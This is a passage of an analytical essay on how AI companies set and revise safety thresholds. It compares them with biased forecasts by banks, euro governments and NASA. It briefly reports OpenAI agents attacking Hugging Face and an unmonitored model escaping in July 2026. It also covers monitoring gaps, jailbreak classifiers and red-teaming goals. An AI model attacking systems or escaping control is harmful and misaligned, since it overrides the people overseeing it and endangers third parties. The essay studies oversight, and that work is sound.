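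Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its present resistance to jailbreaks without a policy much like this one. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, the company's main technical defence, largely because of pressure from the policy. He emphasises coordination even more. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products without making them slow or costly, while other staff handled complaints about blocked requests, decided which customers could have exemptions, and made sure partners selling access to the models used the same protections.

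Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. They learned from the policy that the company's leaders had made this a goal, and one officer tracked decisions across departments. Writing a public report on the safeguards also helped. Staff who later wanted to relax a protection would point out that they'd have to explain the change in the next version.

This is one participant's judgement, since nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. It is believable because the work depended on many departments that would otherwise have had different priorities. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

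He calls the effect on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and focus on model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. An important measure was limiting how fast data can leave the company's network. A thief could copy a one-terabyte file in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but would need more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives the company time to notice.

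Karnofsky considers these limits a fairly good bet, but he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would protect the company against a wider range of attacks. Staff could see whether they were meeting the ASL-3 standard, but no threshold depended on these improvements. Something similar happened at the company in He and colleagues' study, where engineers merged more code while human review declined.

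OpenAI also describes a threshold as a reason to prepare. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI outlined how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests and adding security controls. But an accident can also prompt safety work. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that the increase accelerated significantly after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

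### How hard should a safety goal be?

Karnofsky concludes that a safety goal works best when it is ambitious, achievable and clearly beneficial. He says the jailbreak goal was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. Staff understood the ASL-3 security goal in two ways. One interpretation was achievable but not very ambitious, and the other was ambitious but unrealistic.

The goals for the next level were nowhere near achievable, and the urgency of the earlier work disappeared. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He compares this to a runner who runs a faster 5K by trying to beat a personal record than by trying to beat the world record.

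The obvious objection to setting achievable goals is that the danger doesn't depend on what a company can achieve. If a model is valuable enough for a foreign intelligence service to steal, a company that meets an achievable goal of stopping ordinary criminals may still lose it. Falling short of the necessary security may put many people outside the company at risk. The old goals came from estimates of what would keep risk low, so the gap between those goals and the company's abilities helped show how far it was from keeping risk low.

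What counts as "achievable" also depends on what a company is willing to give up. Karnofsky's claim that security against state attackers was out of reach assumes that Anthropic keeps developing models quickly. It might have been possible with a pause of several years, which he rejects because he thinks competitors would carry on. He may be right, but staff who want to avoid a delay can then argue that a safeguard is not achievable, just as they could previously argue that a model had not crossed the threshold.

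Karnofsky accepts much of this. He does not believe company policies alone can make the risk very low, and Anthropic kept the more demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry when it replaced its commitments with goals. His argument is therefore about how to get the most safety work out of one company, and it doesn't show that the result would be safe enough for the company to go ahead. A company could publish an achievable goal next to an estimate of what low risk would require, and publish updates on the gap between them.

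### A footnote in May 2025

Critics of safety policies say companies change their safety thresholds as models approach them. Anthropic changed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and activated it days later. Before the change, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (highly skilled employees working for a foreign government) from the threats the standard covered. The amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

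So the standard no longer covered a skilled engineer who steals a model to sell it, or a less skilled employee recruited by a government. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" in its public log and referred readers to the policy's changelog for details.

Karnofsky's later account gives the best defence of the change. Some staff had believed the standard was meant to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he thinks would have been unrealistic in the time available. Others had always assumed the standard did not cover such insiders, so they saw the amendment as only a clarification.

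But an employee with authorised access is already past most of the barriers that stop an outsider, so leaving out skilled employees is a substantial exception. The October 2024 plans had included a programme against insider threats, simulated insider attacks, and a rule that several people must approve access to model weights.

The plans weren't binding, and Anthropic may have carried them out anyway. The amendment changed what the company had to achieve to say that it met its standard. If it couldn't stop a skilled insider by May, it could instead have activated the other protections, admitted that it fell short on this one and set a date for fixing it. The old policy might then have required it to hold back its new model, which would have been expensive.

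The timing and direction of the change are consistent with the accusation, but they don't establish Anthropic's motive. They also count somewhat against the idea that thresholds mainly distort judgements about models. In the same month, Anthropic cautiously treated a capability threshold as possibly crossed without proof, but narrowed the safeguards that crossing it required. A company has less reason to understate a model's abilities if it also decides which safeguards those abilities require. Anyone checking whether a company has shifted its standards should therefore compare the required safeguards over time as well as the thresholds.

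### OpenAI's rules and the arrival of Astra

OpenAI announced a larger revision, to its Preparedness Framework, at an equally awkward time. The announcement came on 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, so the company was rewriting its rules for the most dangerous models just as it had to apply them for the first time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) points out that most of the framework dated back to 2023.

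OpenAI gave its reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said that developing and testing models inside the company had become riskier, and that it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, with safeguards that cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

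*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, as a result of that choice, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is a clear case of a company underestimating risk. It could have been an honest mistake, but the low estimate also saved the company computing power, because monitoring uses a lot of it.

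The changes OpenAI described in August made its rules stricter, which a company trying to escape its own threshold would be unlikely to do. OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That was below the capability level at which its 2025 framework required safeguards during development. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

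The critics' case rests on OpenAI's earlier choices and on how much remains unpublished. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version an improvement but "underspecified and totally inadequate". It criticized OpenAI for not saying how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, which left the framework weak as a commitment. OpenAI had sixteen months to fill such gaps before Astra, but it ended up having to decide what its rules meant while a launch was waiting, when staff have the most to gain from a lenient answer.

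The 2025 version had also loosened the rules by no longer tracking persuasion, for which the first version had set a Critical threshold. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that society can't be left to deal with persuasion at the Critical level, and that a company has to track a risk long before it becomes a problem. Removing a category loosens the rules more than raising its threshold would, because it leaves no threshold for a model to cross.

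OpenAI also added a clause that lets it "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective. OpenAI did not invoke this clause when it explained its August changes. If it does, its own staff will judge whether the conditions hold.

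Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI reorganised these staff within weeks of its hardest decision about a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold, and released the model two days later with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. This is good evidence that companies will not always deny having crossed their highest threshold. It is weaker evidence about thresholds that require a long pause, because OpenAI could declare the crossing and still launch the same week.

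Since then OpenAI has published parts of a new approach. In its guidelines on safety cases of 28 September, it wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it reported that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. But it does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by mid-November, three months after announcing one.

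In its November post, OpenAI writes that its decisions about safeguards "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, recommending safeguards is the group's regular job. The difference may be only loose wording in a blog post. But if the final text of the new framework also makes the group's review optional, OpenAI will have weakened its main internal check on the people who want to launch.

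OpenAI has less freedom to revise the rules it follows to meet its legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act. It sets these out in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and says that its voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A company could therefore loosen its voluntary thresholds and still comply with the law.

### Where Astra's computing power went

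How strongly a company wants to avoid crossing a threshold depends on how much it would lose by doing so, and OpenAI's data from the week after it restricted Astra give some idea of this. GPUs for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those for other models rose by 17.2%, which OpenAI calculates made up for about 85% of the drop.

We can also work out the relative size of each group from these figures. If Astra-class work began with 100 GPUs, it lost about 59 and other models gained about 50. That gain was a 17.2% increase, so the other models must have started with about 293 GPUs.

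| Work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

Astra's share fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, but the total fell by only around 2%. OpenAI sees this as a sign that researchers moved some of their training and experiments to other models, which matches what its staff reported informally.

This makes C in the opening formula smaller than the 59.2% suggests and weakens the incentive to deny that a threshold was crossed. The chips stayed in use, although researchers presumably moved to work they valued less. GPU counts also leave out the time staff spent rebuilding their systems.

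However, the shift makes the threshold less effective at slowing research. Restricting a model addresses the danger from its hacking ability even if everyone else keeps working. But a restriction that leaves 98% of the computing power in use does little if the danger is that AI research as a whole is moving too fast.

The data cover only one kind of training, reinforcement learning, over about a week, and use of Astra had already dropped after OpenAI tightened its research systems on 20 July. Most of the Astra work between then and 6 August tested safety and security improvements, so the restriction probably interrupted some safety work too. A longer restriction might disrupt research more, because researchers would run out of useful things to do with weaker models.

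### Letting outsiders judge

A company can reduce the incentive to understate risk by letting people who lose nothing from a pause judge the risk. OpenAI moved towards this in November 2026, when it announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access".

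Several researchers said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow assignments, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Assessors from one group, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

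These limits matter because test scores would not show the pressure that Karnofsky described. An assessor would have to hear about it from the people who felt it, and an employee who doubts an official finding may not want to say so while the company is listening. METR found the understatement in Anthropic's August report with the help of staff interviews and internal data.

Outside reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to review the company. A reviewer hoping for such donations could risk losing them by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold.

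## What happened when other fields used forecasts as pass marks?

Banks and governments have long worked under rules that turn their own forecasts into pass marks. A bank's estimate of its risk can determine how much money its shareholders must put at stake, and a government's budget forecast can determine whether it has to cut spending. Researchers can check thousands of these forecasts for bias by comparing them with what later happened, but no comparable record exists for AI safety thresholds.

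### A bank's worst trading days

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must fund part of this business with equity capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The international Basel rules let a large bank calculate the required amount from its own risk model. The model produces a "value-at-risk", a daily loss that the bank expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. A bank that reports a lower figure needs less capital, so it has a reason to understate its risk, much as an AI company does when crossing a threshold would be expensive.

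Supervisors check the forecasts with a backtest, which counts the days when losses exceeded the forecast. Losses should exceed an accurate 99% forecast about 2.5 times in 250 trading days, roughly a year. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets no penalty for up to four exceedances. At the fifth, the multiplier that supervisors apply to the model's capital requirement rises from 1.50 to 1.70. At the tenth, it reaches 2.00 and the supervisor can forbid the bank to use the model.

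An accurate model can have an unlucky year, and a bad one can have a lucky year. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the chance of each mistake for different cut-offs:

| Cut-off for rejecting a model | Rejects an accurate model (1% of days exceeded) | Accepts a model exceeded on 2% of days | Accepts a model exceeded on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceedances | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
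| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | Under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

No single cut-off makes it rare both to fail an accurate model and to pass an inaccurate one, so the Basel Committee uses three zones instead of one pass mark. A model with up to four exceedances is in the green zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. In the amber zone between them, the bank has to hold more capital and defend its model.

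*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly reports by 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013. If the banks' risk forecasts had been accurate, losses would have exceeded them an average of 0.63 times a quarter. The actual average was close to this, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The banks overestimated their risk in calm years and badly underestimated it in the crisis.

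The crisis surprised almost everyone, so these averages don't show that banks understated their risk on purpose. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower, its losses exceeded its forecast 1.17 more times in the next quarter. Riskier trading alone can't explain the extra misses, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%.

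The researchers also looked at banks that had already used up their green-zone allowance. A bank with four to eight exceedances in the past three quarters could expect extra scrutiny whatever it did, so it had less to lose from another one. These banks averaged 2.38 exceedances in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The researchers argue that the quality of banks' models is unlikely to change sharply at that cutoff. However, the first group contains only 24 observations, and a bank with many recent exceedances may have a worse model.

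Most of the evidence comes from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues left those years out and kept their controls for bank and quarter, they could no longer distinguish the effect of low capital from zero. They also found that reported risk responded less to recent market swings when a bank was short of capital, which suggests that banks were using their discretion, but this result was statistically weak. A bank chooses how much past data to use and how to weight it, just as the staff testing an AI model choose prompts and scoring rules.

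The comparison with AI is limited mainly because AI forecasts have far fewer outcomes to check against. A bank gets about 250 a year, while a company that tests a model's capabilities every six months gets two. A safety team also hopes that the harm it forecasts will never happen.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

Business loans allow a more direct test, because several banks often lend to the same company. Under rules that took effect in 2007, large German banks could use their own estimates of a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year to calculate the capital they had to hold against these loans. Supervisors approved the banks' models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others.

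Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this to study 45 banks from 2008 to 2012. They compared different banks' estimates of the same company's default risk in the same year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The banks should have been estimating the same thing, because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them.

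Across all the loans, the default estimates that determined capital averaged 1.8% and the others 2.6%, yet borrowers in the first group defaulted more often. Banks also charged them more interest, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%. This suggests the banks knew about the risk when they priced the loans, even though the estimates they gave supervisors didn't reflect it.

The bias was greatest where it saved the most capital. The formula that converts default estimates into capital requirements is set up so that lowering an estimate slightly saves more capital when the estimate is already low. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks forecast that about 0.06% of borrowers would default, but 0.53% did. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76% for the part of the loans without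 collateral.

The bias came mainly from new loans. Banks did not lower their existing estimates when a group of loans moved to the new rules, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. In 2009, banks' estimates were too low by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the rules took effect than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavourable information that requires judgement, such as doubts about a company's managers.

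Approval of the models did not prevent this, even though the approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. A model can rank borrowers well while underestimating every borrower's risk. A capability test could also rank AI models correctly but score them all too low to be reliably compared with a safety threshold.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a similar pattern among banks that had jointly lent to the same borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and their estimates explained the loans’ prices less well.

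Because the borrower and the year were the same, this is the best evidence among these cases that forecasts become biased when forecasters can lose something because of the result. To repeat the comparison for AI, two teams would have to test the same model, with only one of them losing something if the result were high. AI companies may also respond differently from banks, because their mistakes could kill people, while a bad loan mostly loses money.

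### Budget forecasts and the 3% limit

The Stability and Growth Pact requires countries that use the euro to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. A government that expects to exceed the limit can raise taxes or cut spending, but it can also forecast faster growth, which makes the expected deficit smaller.

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries, 26 of them in Europe. On average the forecasts were too optimistic, and more so the further ahead they looked:

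| Years ahead | Budget balance, average excess | Economic growth, average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| 3 | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

Larger errors at longer horizons are normal, but honest forecasters should be too pessimistic about as often as they are too optimistic. Frankel attributes the excess optimism to uncertainty, which leaves room for wishful thinking. A judgement about a dangerous capability leaves similar room when the test results are unclear, as a three-year budget forecast does.

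The 3% rule seems to have made the bias worse. In forecasts two years ahead, countries subject to the rule overestimated their budget balance by about 0.9% of GDP more than other countries did. The differences at one and three years were smaller and could be due to chance. The pattern was clearest in booms, which officials treated as if they would last. Among countries subject to the rule, the two-year budget forecast was too high by about another 0.5% of GDP for every 1% that output was above its long-run trend.

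In *Overoptimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, Frankel and Schreger argue that euro governments used optimistic forecasts to postpone painful changes, and that such forecasts can defeat a legal cap on deficits. Their later paper, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, reports that from 1999 to 2007 these governments avoided forecasting deficits above 3%, even when doing so would have been more accurate. Private forecasters, who had no limit to meet, did not avoid such forecasts.

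Governments can make overly optimistic forecasts even when they have no limit to meet. The United States and Britain were not bound by the euro rule, but they overestimated their budget balances by about 3% of GDP three years ahead. Frankel also notes that an official forecast may be a target, which a government sets high in the hope of a better result. This makes it hard to tell deliberate bias from ambition, and the same problem arises when an AI company calls a date both a belief and a goal.

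Governments are a less exact comparison than banks. Countries that adopted the euro differ from others in many ways besides the rule, and many of the forecasts cover the same boom and crisis. The rule also failed at a different point from where an AI threshold is most likely to fail. Anyone could see a country's deficit once the year was over, but outsiders may never learn what an unreleased AI model could do.

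### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven crew members. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely the agency was to lose a shuttle on any one flight. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the lowest.

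If the risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as management estimated, NASA could have launched one every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one. It flew 135 missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011, and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of at least two losses would have been about 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, but about one in a million at management's figure.

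NASA argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be. An agency that wouldn't fly people at a 1 in 100 risk can cancel the flight, reduce the risk, or persuade itself that the risk is lower. Feynman could not tell whether managers exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding or believed their own estimate because they were out of touch with their engineers.

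He also criticised how NASA reasoned about safety margins. Rubber O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded one of these seals to a depth of one-third of its radius, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the damage showed that something was wrong and not fully understood. An AI company would make the same mistake if its model unexpectedly completed a third of a dangerous task and the company treated the other two-thirds as its safety margin.

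The shuttle is a single case, and Feynman investigated it after a disaster, when people may remember their doubts differently, so it can't show how often managers understate risk. It does show that estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of 1,000 within one organisation, and that an outsider may see only the lower figure. A company could publish the range of its staff's estimates and say how close each group is to the work.

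### Moore's law becomes a schedule

All these forecasts were too optimistic about safety or money, but using a forecast as a target can also help it come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years, growing about 1,000-fold. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, which implies 32-fold growth in a decade. His prediction became known as Moore's law.

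In the 1990s the semiconductor industry turned the trend into a shared roadmap. It listed what chipmakers would need in future years and which technical problems had no known solution. A new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software from many different companies, and a company that was ready much earlier than the others would waste money. A common schedule let them all invest for the same date. Companies also had reason to fear that a rival would meet the schedule if they did not.

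The forecast therefore probably helped to make itself true, although nobody can observe the same industry without a roadmap. Demand for better computers would have pushed chipmakers forward anyway. Moore also revised his forecast, which gave it a better record than it would have had unchanged. The industry ended its international roadmap in 2016, when keeping up the old pace had become much harder and more expensive.

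Progress on the measure also stopped bringing part of what customers wanted. From the mid-2000s the number of transistors on a chip kept growing quickly, but processor clock speeds, which had risen with it for decades, levelled off. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helped only software that could split up its work.

An AI company that announces a date for an automated researcher may have a similar effect on its own staff, suppliers and rivals. If so, the forecast is no longer independent of the plan. If a safety team schedules its safeguards using a forecast made before the company adopted the goal, they may come too late, because the goal has given people a reason to get there sooner. Chip generations were also much easier to define than an automated researcher, so the companies in the roadmap could tell whether they were on schedule.

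### Just short of a goal

Banks, governments and NASA had many reasons for reporting what they did. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma isolated the effect of a goal in a laboratory experiment. Participants made words from sets of letters, then checked their own work and reported how many valid words they had made. The researchers told some participants to do their best and gave others a specific goal, with or without a cash reward for reaching it. They could later compare the reports with what participants had written.

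People who had missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than people who were only trying to do their best. This was true even when reaching the goal earned them nothing. They were especially likely to do so when they had fallen just short.

Someone who needs nine words and has eight can reach the goal by inventing one, while someone with four has to invent five. Small choices could matter in the same way near a safety threshold, although the company would want a score below the threshold. If the threshold is 50 and a model scores 51, staff need to reject only one or two answers as doubtful to get below it. If the model scores 70, they would have to reject so many that a reviewer would probably notice.

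If scores just below a threshold are much more common than scores just above it, staff may be adjusting them, as euro governments seem to have done with forecasts near 3%. But an auditor would need dozens of results to see such a pattern, and an AI company may have only a handful near any one threshold. It would then be more useful to check every doubtful choice behind a score just below the threshold and ask whether staff would have made the same choice if the score had been far from it.

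The experiment is good evidence that a goal alone can cause some misreporting, because the researchers assigned the goals. It is weaker evidence of how much misreporting to expect in a company. Its participants worked alone on word puzzles with little at stake, while capability tests involve teams, records and colleagues who may object. A company's staff may also have much more to gain, and most of the choices they make in a test don't involve lying.

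### Did backtests and independent forecasters help?

The Basel backtest is probably the most thoroughly documented remedy, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose a bank understates its value-at-risk by 20%, as in Begley and colleagues' estimate, and its daily losses are normally distributed. Losses will then exceed the forecast on about 3.1% of days, or nearly eight times a year. Eight exceedances raise the multiplier to 1.88. Because the forecast is 20% too low, the bank must hold capital of about 1.50 times its true value-at-risk (1.88 × 0.8), the same as an honest bank with no penalty.

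The bank therefore holds too little capital until it is caught, and then about the right amount, because the Basel Committee chose the capital increases roughly to bring a bad model back to the 99% standard. The bank also has about a one in ten chance of staying in the green zone for the year. Any real punishment comes from closer scrutiny and the risk of losing permission to use the model.

The results fit this account. Banks were cautious in calm years, and Begley and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they wanted to stay in the green zone. In the crisis, a bank short of capital could gain a lot by waiting, since it might raise money more cheaply by the time the penalty arrived. Begley and colleagues propose larger penalties when capital is scarce. They also propose comparing each bank's exceedances with the average for all banks, which would help supervisors tell a surprise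 shared by all banks from one bank's understatement of its risk. They tested neither proposal, and they had no comparison group of banks without backtests, so they can't say how much worse reporting would have been without them.

A stronger remedy is to let nothing depend on the forecast. In Behn and colleagues' data, default estimates that did not yet determine capital were close to the actual default rate in 2008 and slightly too high in later years. Banks still had reason to make these estimates carefully, because supervisors looked at them when deciding whether to approve a model. The disadvantage was that capital for those loans did not depend on the bank's estimate of their risk. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers argue that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability, but their study did not compare different simple rules.

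Another approach is to judge results instead of forecasts. Frankel found that countries' growth forecasts were too optimistic in the five years before they joined the euro, but he found no such bias in their budget forecasts. He suggests that the budget forecasts were unbiased because admission depended on the budget results countries reported, so optimistic forecasts would not have helped them. For a dangerous AI capability, waiting for results could mean waiting until harm occurs, so this approach works only if a company can judge an earlier, harmless result.

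Stricter accountability can also make forecasts too pessimistic. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, after strengthening its budget rules. Frankel cites research suggesting that officials may have wanted to avoid missing their balanced-budget target. Such caution is useful in a safety forecast, but it makes the forecast less accurate for anyone else who relies on it.

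Chile is the best-known example of independent forecasting. Since reforms in 2000, expert panels insulated from politicians have estimated the long-run trends that determine how much the government may spend. Chile depends heavily on copper, and it saved most of the extra revenue when copper prices rose from 2003 to 2008. Frankel found no optimistic bias in its budget forecasts, and its one-year growth forecasts were too low by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

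He credits the panels, but Chile's budget record in his data starts in 1977, so more than two-thirds of it predates the reform. An unexpected rise in the copper price would also make almost any earlier forecast look cautious. The panels may well have helped, but we can't tell how much from one country and one boom.

Frankel also cites studies in which the White House budget office was less accurate than the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve, and Japan's official growth forecasts were less accurate than private ones. Frankel and Schreger conclude that governments would probably make smaller errors if they used private forecasts in their budgets. They infer this from how accurate private forecasts were when nothing depended on them and the forecasters had little reason to please a finance minister. Private forecasters might come under pressure too if budgets depended on their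 numbers.

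## What holds a company to a published forecast or goal?

AI companies write most of the rules that apply to their own forecasts and goals and can change those rules, whereas a bank can't rewrite the Basel rules when a bad forecast becomes expensive. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time, and replaced it with dated public goals that it grades itself.

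### The promise to pause

Since 2023 Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would stop work if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. But the promise always had an exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. This was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was firmer than it was.

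The rewritten policy has no such promise. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but every other company has that freedom too.

Two narrower promises to delay remain in an appendix about competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its AI research threshold. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weaker safeguards, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the most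 likely situation.

Anthropic argued for the change by saying that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. So the company gave up the promise partly because of a forecast about its rivals, and it had a commercial interest in believing that forecast.

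Williams and Freund think it was better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly than to keep it. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund's first reaction was rather negative, but they came to value the new reports and goals, and they note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

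Even a promise that a company will probably break can be useful, because breaking it attracts attention. Williams and Freund expect much less reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is releasing the model anyway than to a broken promise. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable.

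They worry that under the new system Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest it could have committed to things within its control, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. A company can fail to keep such promises too, as OpenAI did with its pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team, but staff notice within months.

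Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change any part of it. Until it does, the company is still committed to maintaining a public list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, reporting whether it achieves them, and setting new ones when it does. The goals themselves are "not hard commitments", so Anthropic could miss all of them without breaking its word, as long as it disclosed the misses.

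### How Anthropic graded its red-teaming goal

A well-specified goal on the roadmap has a result, a target date, a stated level of confidence and a test of success. One example, archived in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), concerns red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses.

| Part | Red-teaming goal, as set in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Result | An internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all participants in the bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them |
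| Target date | 1 January 2027 |
| Confidence | "Moderate", because Anthropic saw a technical path but progress in research is hard to predict |
| Test | A report on whether the internal findings are "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty |

The result and the date make up a target, and the confidence level is a forecast of whether Anthropic will reach it. By publishing both, the company tells readers that it expects to miss some of its goals. But "moderate confidence" could mean 55% or 80%, so nobody can check later whether it was well calibrated.

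Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, 87 days early, because its automated system had not lost any of the 24 comparisons with the best human submissions. The comparisons covered eight questions, each tried against three generations of classifiers. The human submissions came from bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September.

This is a strong result, even though the 24 comparisons aren't independent, because each question appears three times. Even if we count only the eight questions, a system with an even chance of losing on each would get through all eight without a loss only once in 256 attempts.

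It is less clear whether Anthropic passed its own test. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. Beating the best single submission also doesn't show that the system found more weaknesses in total. A system that finds one excellent jailbreak for a question wins the comparison even if the participants find thirty decent ones between them.

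Anthropic built the system, ran the comparison and judged the result a pass. It plans to publish a more detailed account, which could resolve both doubts if it includes the chemical weapons results and the number of different jailbreaks on each side of the comparison.

### Met, changed or open

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to its roadmap, detailed enough to include the correction of a mistyped date. This was the status of the other goals on 19 October 2026:

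| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; reported on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met; reported on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Complete the first phase of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | Changed, then "broadly achieved" |
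| Uphold Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Changed in July, retired on 19 October |
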